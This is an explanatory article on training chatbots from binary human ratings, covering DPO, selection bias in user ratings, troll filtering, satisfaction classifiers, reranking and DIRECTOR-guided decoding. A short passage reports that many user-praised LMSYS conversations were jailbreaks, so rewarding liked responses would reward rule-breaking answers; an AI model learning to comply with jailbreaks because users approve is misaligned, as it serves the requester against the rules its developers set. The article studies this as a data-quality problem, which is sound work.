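# Binary good-or-bad human ratings as a training signal for dialogue systems

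## What a good-or-bad rating is and where it enters training

A binary rating is a person's judgment that one message from a dialogue system is good or bad, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, or "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Companies collect these ratings from chatbot users and paid workers, and use them to train later versions of the system. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as among the most common ways to gather feedback on models in public use. The rated message is called the response. The context is everything the model receives before it responds, which includes the conversation so far and any instructions or description of a character to play.

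A person asks a chatbot for small dog breeds that suit people with allergies. The chatbot responds that the standard poodle is an excellent choice because it sheds very little and is the most intelligent breed. The person clicks the thumbs down, perhaps because a standard poodle is not a small dog. But the person may also have wanted several breeds to choose from, or information about temperament, or may know that border collies usually top the rankings of dog intelligence. A developer who opens the log later finds the context, the response and a zero for the thumbs down, and cannot tell from these which fault mattered, what a better response would have contained, or whether this one was slightly off or useless.

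A thumbs down is recorded as the same zero whichever part of the system was at fault. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues collected more detail by paying workers to complete tasks with chatbots that searched the internet. The workers marked each response satisfactory or not. If it was unsatisfactory, they described the problem and chose a cause, which could be a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. They then supplied a better query, the relevant passage or a better response. In the training data from the first round, workers found fault with 18,655 of 38,523 responses. They attributed 28% of these faults to the search query, 37% to the use of the results, and 35% to something else.

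### Kinds of feedback

Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, treat human feedback as a function that takes a context and one or more responses and returns a judgement. For a binary rating, the function is $h: X \times Y \to \{0,1\}$, where $X$ is the set of contexts and $Y$ the set of responses. They concede that this is a simplification, because two people may rate the same response differently and a single function cannot represent both ratings. Other common kinds of feedback differ in their inputs and outputs.

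| Kind | What the person does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Binary rating | Marks one response good or bad | A 0 or a 1 |
| Graded rating | Scores one response on a longer scale, such as 1 to 5 | A number |
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two responses to the same context | A winner and a loser |
| Free text | Describes what is wrong or right | A comment that still needs interpreting |
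| Written correction | Writes or edits a better response | A response to imitate, and a pair: new version over old |

Some kinds of rating can be converted into others. A developer can split a five-point scale in the middle to get binary ratings or, as Lambert describes, take several scored responses to one context and pair the best with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred response is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred. Binary ratings from a live product can rarely be converted into pairs, because the product shows one response at a time, and a thumbs up in one conversation and a thumbs down in another don't share a context. Such ratings are unpaired data, and the lack of pairs causes much of the difficulty in using them.

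A written comment can explain why a reviewer rated a response good or bad, which the rating alone does not. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humorous story about a particular profession that a reviewer marks as inappropriate. A model trained only on that mark could learn instead that humour is wrong in general, or that stories should not involve individuals. A one-sentence comment, "do not make fun of a profession", would make the reviewer's objection clear. However, standard training methods need numbers, so they cannot use the comment directly.

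Written corrections avoid that problem because the original and corrected versions form a pair. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs made by revising a single highlighted passage worked better than training it on ordinary choices between two responses. The human evaluation was small, with four annotators and 263 comparisons over 40 prompts.

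Pairwise preferences nevertheless dominate the field, so much that many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from comparisons. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the term more broadly and include binary ratings. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback". Most of the mathematics was developed for pairs, though, so it is easiest to begin with them.

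### The model and its training

A dialogue model is a probability distribution over responses given a context. Write $x$ for the context, $y$ for a response and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. The model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

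Training on feedback means changing $\theta$ so that responses people like become more probable and responses they dislike become less so.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form of fine-tuning. The developer collects example responses and adjusts $\theta$ to minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on them, which makes the model more likely to reproduce them. Developers usually start later training from a model that has already gone through SFT, and they keep a frozen copy of it. They use this copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far that training has moved the model.

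A reward model is a second model, trained on human judgements, that takes a context and a response and returns a score $r(x, y)$. It stands in for the human judges, who could never rate the enormous number of responses that training produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the dialogue model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual goal as

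$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over contexts and the model's own responses. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses, and it grows as the model drifts from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Without this penalty, the model could start producing strange responses for which the reward model's scores are meaningless, or end up repeating a few high-scoring responses.

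### Learning from pairs

To train a reward model on pairs one needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training consists of finding the scores under which the choices that people really made were most probable.

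The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a context does not change the predicted choices. Pairwise comparisons therefore show which response is better, but not whether either is good. For a binary rating, the person instead judges a single response against whatever they consider acceptable.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF goal above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

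$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. But it depends only on the context, and in the Bradley-Terry formula both responses share a context, so it cancels. What remains of the reward is the first term, which one can write as a difference of logarithms:

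$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This score is positive when the model gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. Putting it in place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that the dialogue model can minimise directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

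In this formula, $D$ is the set of collected pairs, $y_w$ is the response that won, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over those pairs. Minimising the loss raises the score of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$. The step is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks once the ranking is correct. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting of the steps, the model could degenerate.

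### From a rating to a changed model

A single thumbs down has no partner, so the DPO loss cannot use it as it stands. Developers have found three ways round this.

One use of these ratings is to train a satisfaction classifier, a reward model that outputs the probability that a person would rate a response good. It applies the same function $\sigma$ as Bradley-Terry, but to the score of one response instead of the difference between two scores. The developer can then use the classifier to choose training examples or to rerank, generating several candidate responses and sending the one with the highest score. Meta uses such classifiers to choose training examples for its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how the company trained classifiers for five user reactions, including thumbs up, thumbs down and continuing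 the conversation. Each classifier's input includes the character's description. Only the classifiers for thumbs up and for continuing were reliable enough to keep, and they help select responses for further fine-tuning. The main reward still comes from pairwise choices by trained annotators, because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

A developer can also do without a classifier and push probabilities up and down directly. The mildest version is SFT on the responses that got a thumbs up. It is easy and stable, but it throws every thumbs down away, a waste that both Fernandes and colleagues and Chaudhari and colleagues point out. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, can use both marks. It moves the parameters in the direction

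$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is the rating, 1 or 0, $b$ is the rating one would have expected, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change of parameters that makes the response more probable. If $b$ is 0.6, a thumbs up pushes the response up with weight 0.4 and a thumbs down pushes it down with weight 0.6. Pushing down is the delicate part. Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever the bad response loses goes to other responses, and the rating gives no hint which of those are better.

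The remaining approach, used by KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), keeps DPO's comparison with the reference model but changes the loss to accept one rated response at a time.

### The experiments of 2016

Researchers trained dialogue systems on right-or-wrong signals well before any of these losses existed. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, built ten versions of an exercise in which a scripted teacher asks questions and reacts to the answers. The questions were about very short stories ("Where is Mary?") or facts about films. The learner was a small neural network that picked its answer from a list. In one version the teacher only said whether the answer was right, and gave a reward if it was. In others the teacher added the correct answer or a hint, or gave no reward.

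Weston compared two ways to learn from this. Reward-based imitation is SFT on the rewarded answers, with the rest discarded. Forward prediction ignores the rewards and trains the network to predict what the teacher will say next. With plain yes-or-no feedback, imitation reached 99% accuracy on the stories when half the answers in the training data were correct. On the harder film questions it reached 52%, and only 26% when one answer in a hundred was correct, because there were so few correct answers to imitate. If the teacher also supplied the correct answer, forward prediction reached 58% on the same sparse film data. It also learned the stories almost perfectly without any reward, because a network can only predict "yes, that's right" if it can identify the right answer. This depended partly on wrong answers being evenly spread. When a quarter of all answers in the yes-or-no version were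 a fixed guess of "bathroom", accuracy dropped from 93% to 68%.

Weston's training data came from a fixed, artificial answerer, whereas in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) the model learned from reactions to its own answers over repeated rounds. The teacher rewarded only half of the correct answers, so a reward of 0 did not always mean a wrong answer. Imitation still raised accuracy on the stories from 74% to 98% in six rounds. With forward prediction, accuracy swung between 100% and about 30% in the later rounds. Once the model answered nearly everything correctly, it received too few negative reactions and ended up predicting the same thing every time. Balancing the positive and negative examples fixed this.

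Li and colleagues then paid workers to write questions about films and comment on 10,000 of the model's answers. Rewarding every correct answer raised the accuracy of imitation from 33.3% to 37.5%, comments alone gave 35.8%, and the two together gave 44.1%. The rewards were ones and zeros from the film database's answer key, not from the workers, so they contained none of the carelessness or disagreement that come with human ratings.

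## Who gives the ratings, how often, and what distorts them

Paid workers who give binary ratings judge every response they receive and follow written instructions, and the developer can check their work. To study conversations with Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3, Xu, Ju and colleagues gave workers a trial task, then had three of them judge each message and took the majority verdict (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). Ordinary users get no instructions and nearly always ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but they ask questions they care about, which paid workers can only guess at.

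### How often users rate

BlenderBot 3 went online in August 2022 for adults in the United States. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reports that users rated 5–6% of its messages. Xu and colleagues later counted 2.8 million messages up to mid-November, of which users had rated about 4.5%. About 31% of users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once, and 19% of conversations contained at least one such rating.

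The rate can be much lower in a tool that people use for work. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 regular users they sampled gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. The researchers suggest this is because developers have little reason to interrupt their work. They also had a language model look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the developers' next messages. It found them in about 8% of turns, and seven in eight were negative, perhaps because only a poor response calls for a follow-up.

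People also choose which responses to rate. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), users who click thumbs up or down on responses from Anthropic's model Claude are a self-selected group, and they may do so mainly when a response was notably helpful or bad. Ordinary, adequate responses would then get few ratings.

### Selection bias

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses, 800 of them good, and users rate 2% of the good ones and 6% of the bad ones. The developer receives 16 thumbs up and 12 thumbs down, so 57% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the responses were good. Collecting more ratings would not correct this, since a million responses would bring 16,000 thumbs up and 12,000 thumbs down, which is still 57% positive.

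In general, if a share $q$ of responses is good and users rate good responses at rate $r_+$ and bad ones at rate $r_-$, the share of thumbs up among the ratings is

$$\frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}$$

This equals $q$ only when the two rates are the same, or when all or none of the responses are good. The developer also can't calculate $q$ from the counts alone. Users would give the same 16 thumbs up and 12 thumbs down if 57% of the responses were good and they rated 2.8% of each kind, or if 90% were good and they rated 1.8% of the good ones and 12% of the bad ones.

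BlenderBot 3's users gave a thumbs up to 48% of the messages they rated, while paid workers called 83% of the chatbot's messages good. Xu and colleagues also had workers judge samples of the messages that users had rated. The workers called 90% of the liked messages good, along with 38% of those users had marked as off topic and 53% of those marked as nonsensical. Weighted by the number of messages of each kind, these figures imply that workers would have approved of about half of the disliked messages and 68% of all rated ones. So the users' choice of what to rate accounts for roughly the drop from 83% to 68%, and their disagreement with the workers accounts for the further drop to 48%. It isn't obvious who was right, since the workers were reading someone else's conversation and the users knew what they had wanted from it.

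Selection bias does less harm to training than to estimates of quality. If users are three times as likely to rate a bad response as a good one, whatever the topic, a satisfaction classifier's probabilities will be too low, but its ranking of responses will not change. The ranking becomes distorted when this tendency differs between topics. If people who ask about code complain more readily than people who ask for poems, the classifier will score responses about code too low relative to poems.

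### A statistical correction and its test

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Cisco researchers Morandi and Viswanathan try to estimate the true share of good responses using only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their four-step Bayesian method starts with rough estimates of the unknown quantities, called priors, and adjusts them to fit the data.

1. Software converts the text of each interaction into numbers that reflect its meaning and groups similar ones into topics. For each topic $c$, it counts the interactions $n_c$, the ratings $m_c$ and the thumbs up $y_c$.
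2. The model relates these counts to three unknowns, the topic's true quality $q_c$ and the two rating rates. One expects $n_c q_c r_{+,c}$ thumbs up and $n_c (1-q_c) r_{-,c}$ thumbs down. That makes two equations in three unknowns, so the counts alone cannot settle the matter.
3. Priors on the users' habits fill the gap. The model assumes that users rate around 7% of good responses, most likely between 4% and 11%, and that they are around 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one, most likely between 1.4 and 4.6 times. It makes no strong assumption about quality, but it lets topics with few ratings borrow from the others.
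4. A sampling algorithm finds the range of qualities that fit both the counts and the priors. The overall estimate is the average over topics, weighted by how many interactions each topic has rather than how many ratings.

The method assumes that people give honest thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and that, within a topic, the only thing about a response that affects whether they rate it is whether it was good. It does not account for coordinated abuse.

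Morandi and Viswanathan tested it on simulated users. They took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored each response from 1 to 10, and counted scores of 7 or more as good. The grouping step discarded about half of them because they fitted no topic. Of the rest, 62.5% counted as good. They then simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using a rating rate for each topic and a random ratio between the rates for bad and good responses. The table shows how the error of each estimate, in percentage points, changes as the largest possible ratio rises.

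| Largest ratio of bad to good rating rates | Plain share of thumbs up | Reweighting by topic | Bayesian model, weak priors | Bayesian model, priors on users' habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The model's improvement over the plain average clearly comes from its priors, since without them it is hardly better. With them, it handles strong bias but makes the estimate worse when there is no such bias. The estimate is also imprecise. When the largest ratio was 10, the 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions but was typically 40 points wide.

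The test conditions favoured the method. The simulation drew the rating rates for good responses from a range of 2% to 12%, whose midpoint is the 7% on which the prior is centred, and the simulated users rated 17% of responses, far more than real users do. An operator would have to set the priors from the product's own counts, and for this Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of all responses are good. In the example of 1,000 responses, an operator who assumed this would estimate that users rate bad responses 0.75 times as often as good ones, when the true ratio is 3. They argue that the assumption is harmless as long as true quality lies between 30% and 70%, but the deployment they cite to motivate the work had an estimated quality of 83%. A small sample of responses judged by paid workers, which they recommend as a check, would be a firmer basis for the priors.

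### Careless and hostile raters

When a chatbot is open to the public, some users may rate it dishonestly. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared ways of learning from a mixture of "helpers", who label correctly, and "trolls", who do not. Each simulated user supplied about ten messages and labelled each one safe or unsafe, rather than rating a chatbot's responses. A classifier trained on 200 of these messages had an error rate of 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels.

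All the filters in the table below split the data into parts, train a classifier on all parts but one, and compare its predictions with the users' labels on the part left out. One filter drops each message whose label differs from the prediction. Another drops every message from a user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. A third does both, and a fourth scores each message by a weighted average of its own agreement with the classifier and that of the user's other messages. The last row shows what a perfect filter would achieve.

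| Filter | Trolls flip 80% of labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls send only subtle abuse, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| By message | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| By user | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| By user, then by message | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Weighted average | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Looking at all of a user's labels helps separate mistakes from trolling, since one odd label may be a mistake but eight out of ten suggest a troll. Removing every label from a suspected troll also discards the correct labels that part-time trolls give, so the combined filter does best. Against trolls who flip labels, it caught 83% of the false labels, but nearly half of the examples it removed were correctly labelled. The filters fail when the trolls' messages contain no obvious bad words and no user labels such messages correctly. The classifier then never learns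 that these messages are unsafe, so its predictions match many of the false labels.

Xu and colleagues later applied user-level filtering to 94,428 real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot 3. Filtering raised the accuracy of a satisfaction classifier trained on these ratings only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 judgements by paid workers gave 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. Paid workers had also supplied the correct answers for this test, which favours the classifiers trained on their judgements. Trolling seems to have been a minor problem in these ratings. Even in conversations with many abusive messages, workers called 81% of the liked responses good, compared with 92% in other conversations. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it sincerely, so a filter that removed every abusive user would throw away useful ratings.

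### What users know that a model does not

Because these ratings are noisy, a developer might ask a strong language model to judge the responses instead. Studies disagree about whether users' feedback adds anything to the model's judgments. The two that disagree most directly both examine written feedback, such as a user's next message asking "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

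Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used GPT-4o-mini to find such messages in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They first trained two small models with KTO using only whether the user approved, which is the same information a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives. With the LMSYS data, Mistral-7B improved from 3.1 to 3.9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. Vicuna-7B stayed at 6.1 on MT-Bench and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions.

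Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint shown and once without, and trained the small models on the rewrites. With the WildChat data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.4 to 6.9 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. They suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

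In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its rules, and the users were encouraging it to go on. A developer who rewards every response that users liked would also reward responses to these jailbreaks. Some of the noise came from having to detect feedback in users' messages, which isn't necessary when users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none.

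Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers measure the benefit. They took strong responses to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each, such as by swapping one software library's name for another. They did this in four ways, producing 2,000 faulty responses. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the responses, with or without simulated user feedback. On a subset, they also varied how much the feedback revealed. The table shows how often each model removed the error.

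| What the feedback tells the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the response is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is the closest to a thumbs down. It improves the stronger model by 3 points and the weaker one by 10, although a full explanation helps about three times as much. But the simulated user was always right. Paid workers disagreed with about half of the thumbs down on BlenderBot 3, so a real thumbs down should help less.

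The title's claim rests on how Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the two revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases where Gemini 3 Flash removed the error only with the help of feedback. The judge preferred the corrected response in just 55% of them, and often chose a version that still contained the error but had a better style. On feedback from real conversations it did so in 34%. When a model cannot find an error while revising a response, a similar model tends to miss it while judging, so a user's complaint about that error supplies information the models lack.

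This could explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, since they relied on a reward model and GPT-4 for their evaluations. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues used feedback to repair one response at a time and did not train a model. They also removed all praise and more than half of the complaints from the real feedback, keeping only complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. Human judgments of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed well with the automatic measure on the planted errors but poorly on the real conversations. The safest reading is that complaints contain information a model lacks, but a developer has to select them carefully before training on them.

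### How the interface shapes the ratings

The design of the feedback buttons affects who clicks them and what a click means. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with eBay, examined 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback. The others nearly always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some accepted only negative feedback in their mobile versions. Differences between ratings from phones and computers may therefore come from the feedback forms rather than the users.

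They then had 24 eBay staff assess existing designs and watched 13 eBay users try out a prototype. Most of these users preferred thumbs to the alternatives. One said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". Some were unsure how a flag beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs down. Everyone noticed thumbs placed below the output, but some missed thumbs placed over an image.

Even people who found the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons disagreed about what they were rating. Some thought the buttons below a generated text rated that text, while others thought they rated the whole feature. Interpretations varied further when one output combined text with recommended products. In the training data, all of these become ratings of a single response. Some users who had to report something serious, such as harmful content, looked for a "report" option instead, because they thought the thumbs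 were only for voting. A dataset of thumbs ratings may therefore contain few examples of the worst responses, even if users complained about them elsewhere.

Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs buttons directly below the output, a label that names what the user is rating, and an optional list of reasons with a text box. BlenderBot 3 already asked for a reason after each thumbs down, which let Xu and colleagues find that "off topic" was a more reliable complaint than "nonsensical". *Feedback by Design* (2026) also suggests using interface aids to get more detailed feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) calls for companies to discuss with the public what language models are for, a question that rating buttons can't address.

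The eBay study did not measure how much any design changes the number of ratings or the share that are positive. Such effects would also matter for the statistical correction, because Morandi and Viswanathan expect their priors to carry over to new models only while the feedback interface stays the same. After a redesign, thumbs up could increase because the responses improved or because more satisfied users noticed the button.

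## Turning ratings into a classifier that steers the model

Users of a public chatbot leave most responses unrated, and they can rate a response only after they receive it. A satisfaction classifier helps with both problems because it can score any response, even before the chatbot sends it.

### Training the classifier

The classifier is a neural network that reads the context and the response as one text and outputs a number $f_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. As before, $\sigma$ turns this number into a probability:

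$$p_\phi(x,y) = \sigma\big(f_\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimise the logistic loss, averaged over all rated responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,h\,\log p_\phi(x,y) \;-\; (1-h)\,\log\big(1-p_\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, so only one of the two terms counts for any given rating. If the classifier gives a response a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the person liked it and 2.3 if they disliked it. When raters disagree, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share who approved, so a response that seven people in ten would like should get 0.7.

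The classifier can be much smaller than the dialogue model. Xu and colleagues used a classifier with 311 million parameters, first trained on Reddit discussions, for chatbots with about 3 billion. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier of the same size on 7,768 rated responses from the same conversations between paid workers and chatbots. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on good and bad responses, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier reached about 75% when it read the context and the response, and about 95% when it also read the person's next message.

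On 923 responses from the public chatbot BlenderBot 3, the same two versions reached only 57% and 60%. The paid workers had to explain what was wrong after each bad response, so their next message almost revealed the rating, whereas public users often continue without commenting on the problem. The version that reads the next message can label old conversations, but it cannot help choose between responses that nobody has seen yet.

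### Labelling unrated responses

A developer can run the classifier over stored conversations, mark each unrated response good or bad, and train on these marks as if people had supplied them. This produces far more training data, but the data includes the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 unrated responses are good, and the classifier is right about 60% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, roughly as it was for BlenderBot 3. It then marks 440 responses as bad, but 320 of them are good, so a model trained to avoid all 440 would mostly learn to avoid good responses.

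In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) used a classifier during conversations in which their "self-feeding" chatbot made small talk with paid workers. The classifier read the conversation up to the person's latest message, because a reaction such as "What are you talking about?" shows dissatisfaction much more clearly than the chatbot's own words do. For the training data, workers scored responses from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 1 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied, and dropped the 2s to separate the classes more clearly. The main experiment used only 1,000 of these examples.

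If the predicted satisfaction was above 0.5, the system stored the person's message as an example for the chatbot to imitate. If it was below, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the system stored the answer. In a sample of 200 answers, about half were responses the chatbot could have used word for word, and the rest were suggestions, instructions or lists of options. The chatbot learned to predict these answers as a separate task, similar to the forward prediction of 2016. It did not learn to imitate its own earlier responses, because doing so made it worse.

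The test was to pick the real human reply out of 20 candidates. The table shows how often the chatbot succeeded, depending on how many examples of human-to-human conversation it started with.

| Added from the chatbot's own conversations | 20,000 starting examples | 131,000 starting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied people | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 answers to "what should I have said?" | 37.8% | 45.8% |
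| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

The answers helped more than the satisfied messages, probably because each one addressed a mistake the chatbot had made. The total gain shrank from 9.4 points to 1.6 when the chatbot started with more data. Imitating satisfied people also makes sense only when both sides play the same role, as in small talk. People write requests to an assistant, and the assistant should not learn to respond with requests.

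Public users' next messages can also substitute for missing ratings. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) estimated the quality of BlenderBot's responses from features such as the length and sentiment of the user's next message. In human evaluations, the models they trained this way improved on the original responses, although some signals had unwanted side effects.

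### Choosing among candidates

With reranking, the dialogue model stays unchanged, and the user sees only the candidate that scores highest. If each candidate has an independent chance $g$ of being good, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates is good is

$$1 - (1-g)^n$$

Reranking can only pick the least bad response when every candidate is bad. If a model's responses were good one time in three and independent of each other, ten candidates would include a good one 98% of the time. In practice the candidates are far from independent, because a model that lacks the relevant fact, or has searched the internet for the wrong thing, can easily write ten bad responses in a row.

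The classifier also has to recognise the good candidate, and a longer list gives it more opportunities to be wrong. Suppose it gives a high score to one bad response in twenty. Among 60 independent bad candidates, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets a high score. Generating more candidates helps only if the classifier is accurate enough to sort them.

A developer can instead do the reranking during training. The model generates candidates for old contexts, the classifier picks the best one for each, and SFT makes the model more likely to produce such responses on the first attempt. Users no longer wait while the system writes and scores several candidates. However, the model still learns only from responses it could already write. If the classifier has a bias, such as scoring cheerful responses too high, SFT builds that bias into the model, and removing it is harder than removing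 a separate reranker.

### Guiding each token with DIRECTOR

Guided generation applies the classifier before the response is complete. At each step, the classifier estimates whether the response would be good if it continued with a given token, and tokens with low estimates become less probable. The model can then produce a response that it would almost never have written without the classifier. FUDGE (2021) uses a separate classifier that checks the most likely next tokens one by one, which makes it slow. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the classifier into the dialogue model.

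DIRECTOR is a single network with two output layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. The standard language-model head gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. The classifier head gives each token a separate probability that the text is good if that token comes next. These values need not sum to one, since every token might be good, or none might be. The classifier head computes them all at once, so using it to guide generation adds little time.

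The language-model head learns from ordinary text or from good responses, with the same loss as SFT. The classifier head learns from both good and bad responses, with the logistic loss at every token. A rating applies to a whole response, so the developer copies it to each token, and every word of a disliked response counts as bad. Training alternates between the two kinds of data to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

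where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the classifier. When the model writes a response, it combines the two heads' outputs for each possible next token $y_t$:

$$P(y_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(y_t)\,P_{\text{good}}(y_t)^{\gamma}$$

Both probabilities depend on the context and the tokens so far, and $Z$ rescales the results to sum to one. With $\gamma = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a token, given that the text is good, is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that the text is good with that token in it. With $\gamma = 0$ the classifier has no effect. A developer can change $\gamma$ after training. Arora and colleagues' best model for avoiding unsafe responses used 0.2 in training and 5 in generation.

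Suppose a user has asked for a small dog that suits people with allergies, and the response so far reads "A good choice is the". With invented numbers, and only three possible next tokens, the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | Language-model head | Classifier head | Combined, $\gamma = 1$ | Combined, $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 50% | 0.2 | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| toy | 30% | 0.8 | 50.0% | 74.4% |
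| miniature | 20% | 0.7 | 29.2% | 25.5% |

With $\gamma = 1$, the products are 0.10, 0.24 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives the combined probabilities. On its own, the model would most often have recommended a standard poodle, which is not small, but now it usually recommends a toy poodle. With $\gamma = 5$, it almost never makes this mistake, but it depends much more on the classifier being right.

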